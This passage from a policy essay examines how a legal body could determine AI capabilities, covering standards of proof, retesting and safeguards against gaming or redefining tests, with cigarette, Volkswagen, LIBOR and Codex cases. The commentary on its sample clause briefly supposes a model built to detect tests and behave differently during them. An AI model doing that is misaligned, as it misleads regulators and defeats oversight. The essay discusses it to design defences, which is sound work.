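If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the right standard is 50 per cent, or "more likely than not". If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the standard is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. A 95 per cent standard makes sense only if a false alarm does 19 times as much harm as a miss. That would be an odd assumption for a model that might help attack a power grid, so regulators should not adopt the 95 per cent convention of scientific journals without thinking about it.

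| Tasks solved out of 200 | Probability that the true rate exceeds 50% | Over the threshold at a 10% standard? | At more likely than not? | At a 95% standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.2% | No | No | No |
| 91 | 10.2% | Yes | No | No |
| 104 | 71% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 112 | 95.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 120 | 99.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The probabilities in the table assume that the test works. If the body thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the test had failed in the way described above, even a model that solved 80 tasks would have about a 10 per cent chance of being over the threshold.

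Courts make similar trade-offs, though they rarely express them as numbers. They decide most civil cases for the side that is more likely to be right, because an error in either direction costs somebody about the same amount of money. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. American law also has an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence". In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required it before a state could commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely, reasoning that the person had more to lose from an error than the state did.

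Standards of proof expressed in words leave room for disagreement. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a federal judge in New York asked his colleagues to state them as percentages. Their answers for "clear and convincing" ranged from 60 to 75 per cent, so some would have accepted the 71 per cent in the example and others would not. Their answers for "beyond reasonable doubt" ranged from 76 to 95 per cent. A law on AI capabilities can avoid this disagreement by setting the standard as a number, since the test result is also a number.

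Legislators should set the standard of proof when they set the threshold, because how much worse a miss is than a false alarm is a policy question. They should also word the finding carefully. At a 10 per cent standard, the body could announce that a model "has" a capability it most likely lacks, and developers and courts would stop trusting it after a few such announcements. To get the same outcome with a true finding, the law could require a licence when the body "cannot rule out" the capability with 90 per cent confidence.

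### Who has to prove it

The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence falls short of the standard. With 104 tasks solved, the probability that the model is over the threshold is 71 per cent. Under a 95 per cent standard, a government that had to prove the model was over the threshold would lose, and so would a developer that had to prove it was below, because the probability of that is only 29 per cent. Whoever had the burden would lose at every score from 89 to 111. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the burden would matter only in a near tie.

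A low standard of proof for the government can amount to the same rule as a heavy burden of proof on the developer. If the law requires a licence whenever there is more than a 10 per cent chance that a model is above the threshold, a developer can avoid one only by showing, with at least 90 per cent confidence, that its model is below it. Legislators who argue over the burden and the standard separately may therefore agree to a change in one clause that cancels a change they won in another.

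American law shows how much the burden of proof can matter. A drug company must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For most industrial chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency for decades had to justify any restriction. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, whose dangers were well known, but in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of it, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate.

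One of METR's reviews shows the same effect in AI. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this. The report's staff survey was small and used crude answer options, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. If Anthropic had been required to prove its case from its own report, it might have lost, even though METR thought the conclusion was right.

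For AI, the developer should usually bear the burden of proof once its model meets a screening condition, such as a compute threshold or an index score. The developer has the model, the records and the engineers who know how to get the best from the model, and it would gain by withholding them if it had nothing to prove. Developers can fairly object that nobody can prove an ability absent under every possible harness, but the law can require proof only under a stated budget and a reasonable search for better methods. Because a small company may be unable to pay for hundreds of expensive tasks, the body should run the tests and the developer should only have to supply the evidence.

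Even then, the body should not leave the search for evidence to the developer. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the burden of persuasion. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A determining body could place both on the developer, but still investigate for itself and count any evidence it found that favoured the developer. In the Opus 4.6 case, it would then have reached the same conclusion as METR.

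### When the model changes

Developers update models constantly, and retesting each version in full would be slow and expensive. But if updates weren't tested at all, a developer could submit a weak version and release a strong one. A workable rule would require only a short test for small changes and a full test after further training, a substantial increase in reasoning time, or a new harness that noticeably improves results. The duty to report a change should start when employees begin using the new version, since they may already be using it for the work that concerns the regulator.

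Short tests can miss gradual progress. When two versions each attempt 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 5 points, so the test will usually miss a real gain of 2 points. Five such updates would raise a model's score from 45 to 55 per cent without any one of them standing out. The body should therefore compare each version with the last one it tested in full, and require a new full test after a fixed number of updates even if none has stood out.

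Retesting also lets a developer exploit luck. A model with a true success rate of 52 per cent has about a 26 per cent chance of scoring below 50 per cent on any one set of 200 tasks, and about a 60 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three tries. If the model has not changed, the body should combine the results instead of replacing the old score. If the developer claims to have removed a capability, the body should test the new version as thoroughly as the old one and keep the earlier finding in force until the developer proves its claim.

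## Stopping firms and states from changing the definition

Redefinition means changing a definition, test or threshold so that an unwelcome finding never arises or loses its effect. A developer that expects such a finding can influence the people who write the test, or persuade a government to move the threshold, and then comply in full. A developer or government can also leave the definition alone and corrupt the evidence. Tobacco companies, carmakers, banks and finance ministries have tried both, and their cases help to show which safeguards are worth adopting.

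### Writing the test: cigarettes

EU law limits the smoke from a cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide. Laboratories check this with a smoking machine, using methods from ISO, the international standards organisation. Many filters have tiny ventilation holes that let in fresh air and dilute the smoke in the machine, but a smoker's fingers and lips block them. In 2018 RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, tested 100 brands with the holes taped shut and found tar levels 2 to 26 times higher than the official ones. All but one brand broke the legal limits. The biggest gaps were in cigarettes with the lowest official figures. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), from the campaign site TabakNee, puts the average gap at two to three times.

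The manufacturers gained, because they could sell cigarettes that met the limits only in a laboratory. They had also helped to write the method. Tobacco Reporter's *A holey argument* reported that RIVM and the Dutch product safety authority had left a committee working on it because ten of the twelve members worked in the tobacco industry. Baker's *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology* (2014) disputes the charge that the industry devised the method alone and adapted it to suit itself. A definition is less independent when an interested party writes it, though that does not make it wrong, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says of AGI. The industry also seems to have known about the flaw for decades. According to Génération sans tabac's *Tar levels in cigarettes fifteen times higher than legal limits*, Philip Morris developed its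 own test in the 1970s and measured three times as much tar.

In 2018 a Dutch anti-smoking foundation asked the safety authority to take the offending cigarettes off the market. The authority refused, and the case reached the EU's highest court. The court upheld the ISO method, according to its press release *Filter cigarettes* (2022). It held that the industry's part in writing the method did not invalidate it, and it declined to consider studies published after the law passed in 2014. However, the EU had never published the ISO standards in its official journal, so they bound manufacturers but not the general public. A Rotterdam court then sided with the foundation but said it was up to the European Commission to produce a lawful method (DutchNews.nl, 2022).

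The foundation's victory was overturned in 2026. In April, the EU court ruled that people who had been able to read the ISO standards could not demand a different method, according to its press release *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026). The foundation had read the standards while preparing its case. On 13 October, a Dutch appeal court annulled the order to enforce the limits, and Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reported that the court's ruling was final. Eight years of litigation have produced no reform. The Commission can update the method, but nobody outside the EU's institutions can force it to. TabakNee reports that even the Dutch authority and health ministry, which fought the foundation in court, agree in principle that the method is inadequate.

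The judges' position is easier to defend than it looks. If laboratories covered the filter holes and the limits stayed the same, almost every cigarette in Europe would become illegal, and no legislature has openly voted for that. How strict a limit is depends on its test, so changing either changes the policy. The same is true of an AI threshold, because a pass mark of 50 per cent is stricter when the examiner has a better harness.

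### Gaming the test: Volkswagen

Volkswagen built cars that recognised the emissions test, so it did not need to influence the test itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* covers about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016, whose software turned the full emissions controls on only during testing. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency as saying that the software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. These inputs matched the official test procedure, which was public and predictable.

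Volkswagen avoided having to build diesels that were clean all the time. The agency's routine checks missed the fraud. It came to light because a non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator (CARB), reports that their results prompted an official investigation and that Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The first of the cars had gone on sale about seven years earlier. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims.

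Like the cigarettes, the cars did well in the laboratory and badly in use. American law sets emissions limits and also bans "defeat devices", meaning anything that bypasses a required emissions control, so the agency could act against cars that had passed every official test. EU tobacco law, by contrast, judges a cigarette only by its ISO result.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the agency announced screening for defeat devices. The screening seems to have worked, because in January 2017 the agency used results from its expanded testing to accuse Fiat Chrysler over about 104,000 diesel vehicles. The EU introduced road tests the same year, but at first it let new cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 a court annulled the allowance because the Commission had no power to relax a limit that legislators had set. A higher court reversed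 that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to sue, which left open whether officials could weaken a limit while improving the test.

### Supplying the figure: LIBOR

LIBOR was a family of interest rates. Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow, and the administrator discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. Contracts worth an estimated $400 trillion once referred to these rates, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). The panel banks were parties to many of those contracts.

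A bank could profit even from a submission that the administrator discarded. Suppose sixteen banks submit rates and the administrator averages the middle eight. A bank whose honest figure is 3.00 per cent submits 2.90 per cent instead and drops out of the middle, so another bank's submission of 2.96 per cent takes its place. The average falls by 0.04/8, or 0.005 percentage points. If the first bank owes three months' interest on $10 billion, it saves about $125,000.

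During the financial crisis the banks had a further motive to submit low rates, because a high rate suggested that other lenders did not trust them. The American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, found that senior managers at Barclays had ordered artificially low submissions from August 2007 until early 2009 (Treasury & Risk, *Barclays settles Libor probes*, 2012). Wall Street Journal reporters questioned the banks' figures in 2008, but the CFTC did not announce its $200 million penalty against Barclays until June 2012 (CFTC, 2012).

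It was harder to convict individuals. In *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of two traders, one of whom, Tom Hayes, had received a 14-year sentence. Hayes admitted trying to influence submissions to benefit his trades, but he denied asking anyone to submit a rate they did not believe in. A bank could often borrow at a range of rates, so its submission was a matter of opinion. The court held that the jury should have decided whether the opinions were genuine, but that the trial judge had in effect decided this for them. It added that a properly directed jury would have had ample evidence to convict Hayes.

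Britain first tried to reform LIBOR by putting it under official supervision and giving it a new administrator. This did not solve the underlying problem. In 2017 the FCA, the British financial regulator, said there was too little real borrowing for the rates to measure. Regulators then phased LIBOR out, and the last rates ended on 30 September 2024. The replacements are based on actual transactions, so banks have much less room to choose a convenient answer. A determining body that asked developers to estimate how much of their research is done by AI would have the same problem as LIBOR, because a developer could pick whichever end of an honest range suited it.

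### Falsifying the statistics: Greece

EU countries are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. In spring 2009 Greece forecast a deficit of 3.7 per cent for that year. A new government elected in October raised the forecast to 12.5 per cent. It also raised the figure for 2008, a year that had already ended, from 5.0 to 7.7 per cent. The recession explains part of the jump in the 2009 forecast, but a Commission inquiry in January 2010 found deliberate misreporting as well as poor methods. The misreporting gave the outgoing government a better record to show voters and let the state borrow more cheaply than it could have if lenders had known the truth.

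The Commission had less excuse than the lenders for being surprised. Its statistical office, Eurostat, had already corrected several years of Greek deficit figures in 2004. The Commission then asked for the power to audit member states' national accounts, but the states did not agree until 2010.

Greece made its statistics office independent in 2010 and appointed Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the International Monetary Fund, to run it. That November he reported a 2009 deficit of 15.4 per cent of GDP, and Eurostat accepted the figure without reservation. His critics accused him of inflating it to justify harsh budget cuts. Prosecutors charged him in 2013, and Greek courts repeatedly dropped and revived the most serious charges before dropping them for good in 2019. But in 2017 an Athens court convicted him of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without letting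 his board vote on them, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair trial, because its supreme court had not explained why it refused to refer a question of EU law to the EU's court.

The reforms improved the statistics. Eurostat continued to accept Greece's figures, and the EU gained the power to fine governments for misreporting, which it used against Spain in 2015. But the reforms did not protect Georgiou, the statistician. His opponents could attack him for the way he had approved the deficit figure, without changing the definition of a deficit or proving the figure wrong. A law creating a determining body should therefore state who signs a finding and that nobody outside the body may vote on it.

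### Changing the standard under pressure: bank accounts in 2008

In 2008 international accounting rules required banks to value assets held for trading at market prices, so banks had to record a loss as soon as prices fell. American rules let banks move such assets into another category in rare circumstances. On 7 October EU finance ministers asked for the same option for European banks and wanted it to cover the quarter that had just ended, according to a European Commission statement carried by Mondo Visione (2008).

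The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), the private body in London that writes the rules, agreed within a week. It issued *Reclassification of Financial Assets (Amendments to IAS 39 and IFRS 7)* (2008) on 13 October, with an effective date of 1 July, and published no draft for comment. Philstar's *Reclassification financial assets* (2008), which carried an update by the accounting firm KPMG, called this "unusual" and said the board's trustees had allowed it to suspend its normal procedure. An EU committee approved the change unanimously on 15 October, according to IAS Plus' *EC Declaration on IAS 39 and IFRS 7* (2008).

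Banks gained most from the earlier effective date. Suppose a bank held a bond worth €100 on 1 July and €80 at the end of September. By October the bank knew which of its bonds had fallen, and it could move this one to the new category as of 1 July, leaving the €20 fall out of its trading losses. Mazars' *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39* found that eleven of the twelve European banks it examined had used the amendment, avoiding losses of €13.5 billion.

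All of this happened in public. The amendment had a reasonable case behind it, since panic had made some market prices unreliable and American banks could already move assets in this way, but that did not justify letting banks choose which assets to move after they had seen the losses. The IASB was formally independent, but the EU could rewrite the rule for European companies, and the board's chairman, David Tweedie, later said that the EU had been ready to do so. Two weeks after the amendment, the European Commission was asking for three further changes, according to IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008).

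The trustees later barred the board from changing its rules without consultation. It can consult for less than 30 days only if three-quarters of the trustees agree. In the next emergency, when the pandemic disrupted rents in 2020, the board followed this requirement and consulted for 14 days before it changed its rules on leases.

### Safeguards and what they cost

One committee should write the test and another body should apply it, so that whoever decides a case cannot adjust the definition to fit the result. But the people applying a test are usually the first to notice its faults, so they need a way to ask for corrections, and should do so publicly. Separation alone is not enough. The IASB did not decide what went into any bank's accounts, but it still gave way to governments that could take away its authority.

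When a case opens, the body should record which version of the test applies and use it until the case ends. A developer may then receive a finding from a test with a known flaw, or hurry to submit a model before a stricter version takes effect. The body can limit both problems by retesting the model under the new version after a few months. Banning all changes to the test while any case is open would be a mistake, because developers release models so often that some case would always be open and the test might never change.

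Requiring a large majority makes a test harder to weaken. It also prevents narrow decisions like the one in 2012, when the commission behind the Codex international food standards approved limits for a livestock drug by 69 votes to 67. But it can also protect a bad test. ISO standards need 75 per cent of the votes of national and regional bodies, according to *Normative Approaches for Oral Health*, so a minority of just over a quarter can keep an outdated method in place. The neutral body should therefore require a large majority and published reasons to loosen a test, but only a simple majority to tighten it. The drawback is that an unnecessarily strict test becomes hard to correct, and established companies might welcome one that burdens their smaller rivals.

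Keeping a reserve of secret tasks and varying the test conditions would make it harder for a developer to repeat Volkswagen's trick. But a body that heard ten cases a year and used 200 new tasks in each would spend $10 million a year on tasks if each took $5,000 to build. Secrecy is also in tension with the 2026 cigarette judgment, in which the EU court held that people must have free access to the measurement methods that a law prescribes. A body could reconcile the two by publishing its method, its task specification and some examples, and releasing the secret tasks once it stops using them.

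Finally, the law can let the body consider a test's purpose as well as its literal terms. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by the research institute LawAI, illustrates the risk of relying on literal terms alone with a 1967 treaty that banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so they did not break the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on better wording until 1979. LawAI recommends stating a rule's purpose clearly in its text.

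Letting the body consider a law's purpose makes the law less predictable, and the body could use this power to redefine the capability the law covers. If the purpose is "preventing dangerous cyberattacks", almost any capable model might meet the definition. The body should be able to reject a score only when it has evidence that the test failed to measure the stated capability, not because it finds a different capability more worrying.

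### When nobody can change the definition

Most of these safeguards make change harder, and a test that nobody can change will eventually measure the wrong thing. LawAI cites a 1992 American law on digital music recording. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become standard household equipment and wrote detailed rules for them, but the law's definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, an appeals court held that the law did not cover the device, though the judges accepted that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

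A test of AI would go out of date much faster. The sample licensing rule gave a model $10,000 of computing power for each attempt to break into a network. If the price of computing halved, the same sum would buy twice as much, and the model might pass without having improved. Meanwhile, companies would have fixed the weaknesses that the test networks still contained, so breaking into the test networks would be weaker evidence of danger to real ones. The test would then be too strict, but it could also be too lenient, because it could miss a dangerous model that used a new kind of attack to which the old test networks were not vulnerable.

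The EU's standard of "high-impact capabilities", which moves with the most advanced models, avoids some of this problem, but a model that can shut down a power station is still dangerous after a rival overtakes it. A safety rule works better if it names a fixed capability and lets experts update the test for it, within limits set by law.

### How the Montreal Protocol updates its limits

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, has an unusually good procedure for this, which distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the limits for a gas that the treaty already controls, for example by bringing forward the date when countries must stop producing it. An amendment adds new gases or obligations and binds only the countries that ratify it.

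Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. A country can then propose an adjustment, which the treaty's secretariat must send to all the others at least six months before they meet. The countries first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the rest. The adjustment needs no ratification by national parliaments, normally takes effect six months after the official notice, and binds every member, including any that voted against it.

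This allowed the treaty to become much stricter within a few years. The 1987 text required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. To control HFCs, replacement gases that warm the climate, they needed an amendment, which they agreed on in 2016. It took effect in 2019 for the countries that had ratified it.

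An AI law could use the same division, with a quick procedure for technical details and a slow one for anything that changes what the law is about. But a review every four years would be far too slow. A technical committee should have less power than the members of the Montreal Protocol, because they are governments and can answer to their voters for tightening a limit. The members have so far made their adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows whether a powerful country would obey one it had voted against.

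### A sample amendment clause

For a licensing law on hacking ability, the clause might read:

> (1) The purpose of the test is to establish whether a model can take control of well-defended computer networks without human help. (2) The Test Committee writes the test and the determining body applies it. Nobody may serve on both. (3) The determining body must decide each case under the version in force when the case opened. No change may apply to an earlier date. (4) The Committee must review the test every six months, and also within 30 days if the determining body, or anyone else with credible evidence, reports that it no longer serves its purpose. The existing version stays in force until a new one replaces it. (5) The Committee may change the tasks, tools, time limits and budgets. Only the legislature may change the capability, the pass mark or the legal consequence. (6) Before it votes,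 the Committee must run the old and new versions on the same reference models. A change loosens the test if any model that passed the old version fails the new one by more than chance would explain. (7) A change that loosens the test requires three-quarters of the Committee's votes, published reasons and 60 days of public consultation. Any other change requires a simple majority, published reasons and 14 days of consultation. (8) If the determining body has evidence that a score does not reflect whether the model has the capability, it may decide on all the evidence, by a two-thirds vote and with published reasons.

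Paragraph 4 would require the Committee to keep the test up to date, a duty the Commission does not have for cigarettes. It would also keep the old test in force if the Committee could not agree on a new one, because if the test expired, anyone who wanted no test would only have to cause delay. Since the legislature created the test, a developer and the determining body could not abolish it by agreement, the way OpenAI and Microsoft abolished their AGI clause.

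The comparison in paragraph 6 matters because people can disagree about whether a change loosens the definition, since new tasks might be harder in some ways and easier in others. Running both versions of the test on the same models gives a practical answer, but the result can be wrong by chance. If the reference set included four models that could each solve 52 per cent of tasks, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that at least one would fall below a 50 per cent threshold on 200 new tasks, even if the new test were exactly as hard as the old one. The Committee would therefore have to run borderline models several times. It would also have to include recent models, because older ones may not be capable enough to reveal a loophole.

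Paragraph 8 would let the body act against a developer that had built a model to detect tests and behave differently during them, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. It would also help a developer whose model had scored too high, perhaps because the test tasks had leaked into its training data. The two-thirds vote should keep the body from setting scores aside merely because it dislikes them.

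Fourteen days may be too little for a small company to respond to a stricter test, and 60 days is a long time to keep an obviously mistaken one. The clause also could not stop the legislature from repealing it, just as the IASB's independence could not stop the EU from threatening to write its own accounting rule. But a committee that had to follow paragraph 3 could not have offered the banks their earlier effective date. The banks would still have wanted relief from future losses, but the losses they had already suffered would have stayed in their accounts.

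## Linking the finding to a legal consequence

A finding that a model can take over well-defended networks has no legal effect until a law, contract or treaty gives it one. The sample licensing rule gives the finding a strong effect, because the developer needs a licence as soon as the determining body makes it, whether or not any official agrees. Lawmakers can instead let someone else decide the consequence. From weakest to strongest, a finding can be a published opinion, a recommendation that another authority has to answer, a presumption that the losing party can rebut, a report to a political body, or a trigger for an automatic consequence.

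### Opinions and recommendations

The opinions of Sweden's Lagrådet, or Council on Legislation, are not binding, but they can give arguments to people who have power. Its members are serving and retired judges from the country's highest courts, and they examine bills before parliament votes. Under chapter 8 of the Instrument of Government, part of Sweden's constitution, the government must ask for their opinion on many kinds of bill or explain why it has not, but it can ignore what they say. In 2018 the judges sharply criticised a bill to let some young asylum seekers stay in Sweden to finish school, but the government went ahead and parliament passed it. A court in Malmö then refused to apply the law because of flaws in its preparation, which Lagrådet had also criticised. A higher court overruled that decision two months later.

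Under section 1135 of Title 49 of the US Code, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The reply must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all. This makes recommendations harder to ignore, but a reply does not guarantee action. The board first called for systems that stop trains automatically in 1970, but Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people.

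### A presumption: Codex food standards

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body whose members are governments, sets international food standards. For drugs given to livestock, a separate committee of independent scientists estimates how much residue people can safely eat and recommends limits. The governments then decide whether to adopt the limits, voting by simple majority if they cannot reach consensus.

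Codex standards are voluntary, but the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* gives them legal effect. Under Article 3.2, a national rule that conforms to an international standard is "deemed to be necessary" to protect health and presumed to comply with trade law. For example, the Codex limit for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, is 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle. If a country adopts that limit and rejects meat containing 15 micrograms per kilogram, an exporting country that objects has to overcome the presumption.

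The agreement does not explain how to rebut the presumption that a rule matching Codex's is lawful, but the WTO's appeal judges confirmed in 1998, in a case about hormone-treated beef, that a country can do so. They also held that a country with a stricter rule than Codex's is not presumed to be breaking the law, but it needs a scientific risk assessment to support the rule and must explain the rule if an affected exporter asks. The European Union lost the hormones case because it had no adequate assessment. It kept its ban anyway, and the United States and Canada responded with trade sanctions.

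The same countries were on opposite sides over ractopamine. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), members chose a secret ballot by 92 to 41, agreed by 68 to 64 to vote on the limits, and adopted them by 69 to 67. One country switching from yes to no would have produced a tie. A Codex limit would make national bans on the drug easier to challenge, as Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explained, so the vote was a win for meat exporters such as the United States and Brazil. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported that EU farm ministers "deplored" the result that October.

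The American delegates, who were hardly neutral, wrote that the scientists had settled nearly all the scientific issues and that the opposition was mostly about consumer concerns. But the EU's own food safety agency had concluded in 2009 that the human data behind the limits, from a study of six volunteers, were too weak. The governments could vote on whether to give the scientists' conclusion legal force without resolving that disagreement, and they could vote according to their trade interests.

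### Referral to a political body: the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Article XII of its statute separates inspection from the decision on whether a state has broken its obligations. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 member states, makes the decision. If it finds a breach, it must call on the state to remedy it and must report the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions but does not have to.

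This leaves room for politics even when nobody disputes the facts. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it nearly to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance. Earlier that year it had found Libya non-compliant after Libya admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme. The cases differed greatly in scale, so the Board's decisions are defensible. But South Korea was also a close American ally, and an outsider cannot tell how much that influenced the Board.

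In 2011 the Board voted by 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. The Council took no action. The Board had turned the inspectors' work into a formal finding, but the finding had no further legal consequence.

### An automatic consequence: Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list. *How chemicals are added to the Proposition 65 list*, from OEHHA, the state office that keeps the list, describes four ways a chemical can be added. One starts with the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, which grades the evidence that substances cause cancer.

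*Chemical Listings by Reference to California Labor Code Section 6382(b)(1)*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires OEHHA to list a chemical that IARC classifies as "carcinogenic to humans". OEHHA must also list one that IARC calls "probably" or "possibly" carcinogenic, if there is sufficient evidence from animals. It gives at least 45 days' notice and takes comments for 30 days, but only on whether IARC's classification meets these conditions. It "shall not consider comments" on the science behind the classification. OEHHA calls such listings "ministerial", meaning that its staff make them without using their own judgement.

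In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate, the main ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup, as probably carcinogenic. California listed it in 2017. The US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed with IARC, but the two were partly answering different questions. IARC considers whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, while a regulator also has to consider the doses people actually receive. A finding on an AI model's capabilities is similarly incomplete, because a model may be capable of harm that nobody is likely to use it to cause.

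Because the state office would not hear arguments about the science, the companies challenged the link between IARC and the warning. Monsanto, which made Roundup, lost in California's courts in 2018, in a ruling that the law firm Severson & Werson summarised as upholding the state's reliance on IARC. Farming groups and businesses had more success in the federal courts, arguing that forcing sellers to print the warning violated their freedom of speech. A judge permanently blocked the warning for glyphosate in June 2020 (The National Law Review, *Ninth Circuit Finds Glyphosate Prop 65 Warning Unconstitutional*), and an appeals court agreed by two votes to one in November 2023 (ELR, *National Ass'n of Wheat Growers v. Bonta*, 2023). The appeals court objected to making sellers warn of a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff, *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses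 Have First Amendment Rights*).

IARC's classification and the Proposition 65 listing stayed in place, but the warning did not. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that federal pesticide law overrides state-law claims that Monsanto should have warned users about glyphosate (NPR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026)). The case was not about Proposition 65, but it further limited the consequences IARC's finding could have under state law.

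Part of California's problem was that Proposition 65 covers chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer", while IARC had called glyphosate only a probable cause. A similar problem had come up in an earlier case, reported in Justia's *Styrene v. Ofc. of Environ. Health Hazard*. The court held that a "possibly carcinogenic" classification was not enough on its own for a listing, because IARC can give it when the evidence from both people and animals is less than sufficient. In a law on AI, an automatic consequence should not imply more than the finding does. The law could make this mistake if it required a developer to tell customers that its model was dangerous when the determining body had found only that it "cannot rule out" a capability.

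### Final limits on the seabed

The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf is hard to place on this scale because its findings take effect only if a government chooses to use them. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has rights to the seabed and its minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The state can claim more if its continental shelf extends further, which depends on measurements such as sediment thickness and the position of the foot of the continental slope.

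The state sends its data to the commission, which consists of 21 scientists elected by the convention's members. They recommend where the outer limit should be. The state sets the limit itself, but under Article 76 the limit is "final and binding" only if it is based on their recommendations. If the state disagrees with them, it can make a new submission.

This gives governments a reason to produce better evidence. Russia made the first submission in 2001, and the commission asked it to revise its Arctic claim. Russia sent ships to collect more data and submitted a revised claim in 2015, most of which the commission accepted in 2023. Similarly, an AI law could let developers seek protection from further investigation by submitting their models and records. A developer would get the protection only if the determining body found its model below the threshold.

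### Does more force bring more conflict?

Binding findings may invite capture because they give developers more to gain from lobbying the body. Suppose a halt would cost a developer $10 billion, and lobbying could reduce the chance of an unwelcome finding by five percentage points. If the halt is automatic, the lobbying is worth up to $500 million to the developer. If ministers order a halt after only one such finding in five, the lobbying is worth up to $100 million, but the developer also has a reason to lobby the ministers.

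Codex provides the best test of this because its standards gained legal force when the WTO agreement took effect in 1995, while its work stayed much the same. *Changing the Codex* (Veggeland and Borgen, 2002) describes the earlier commission as a "gentlemen's club". Governments seldom blocked a standard they disliked, because they could ignore it. *The Codex Alimentarius Commission and its Influence* (Bevilaqua) reports that in July 1995 members adopted limits for five growth hormones by 33 votes to 29 in a secret ballot. Members could not agree to adopt limits for another hormone, given to dairy cows, and were still holding them back in 2012.

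The people attending also changed. Veggeland and Borgen counted the delegates at the committee that writes Codex's general principles and found 62 from 23 countries in 1989 and 193 from 57 countries in 2001. Over the same period, the number from diplomatic services and from trade, finance and foreign ministries rose from 10 to 41. Veggeland and Borgen call this group the majority at the later meetings, but by their own figures it made up about a fifth of the delegates, up from about a sixth. The number of foreign ministry staff rose more strikingly, from none to 14. These counts come from a few meetings of one committee, at a time when world trade was growing anyway, so they support the pattern but don't prove it.

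Other Codex decisions don't fit so well. Members had already fought over the hormone limits and voted them down in 1991, before the WTO existed. Most standards still cause little trouble, and Alemanno and Capodieci note in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (2012) that Codex adopts dozens every year by consensus. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) says that Codex adopted 426 limits on pesticide residues by consensus in 2023. The only standard that needed a vote at that meeting was for zilpaterol, another drug for fattening livestock, which passed 88 to 49. The pesticide limits had the same legal force as the zilpaterol standard, but few of them threatened a ban that a large importer was determined to keep.

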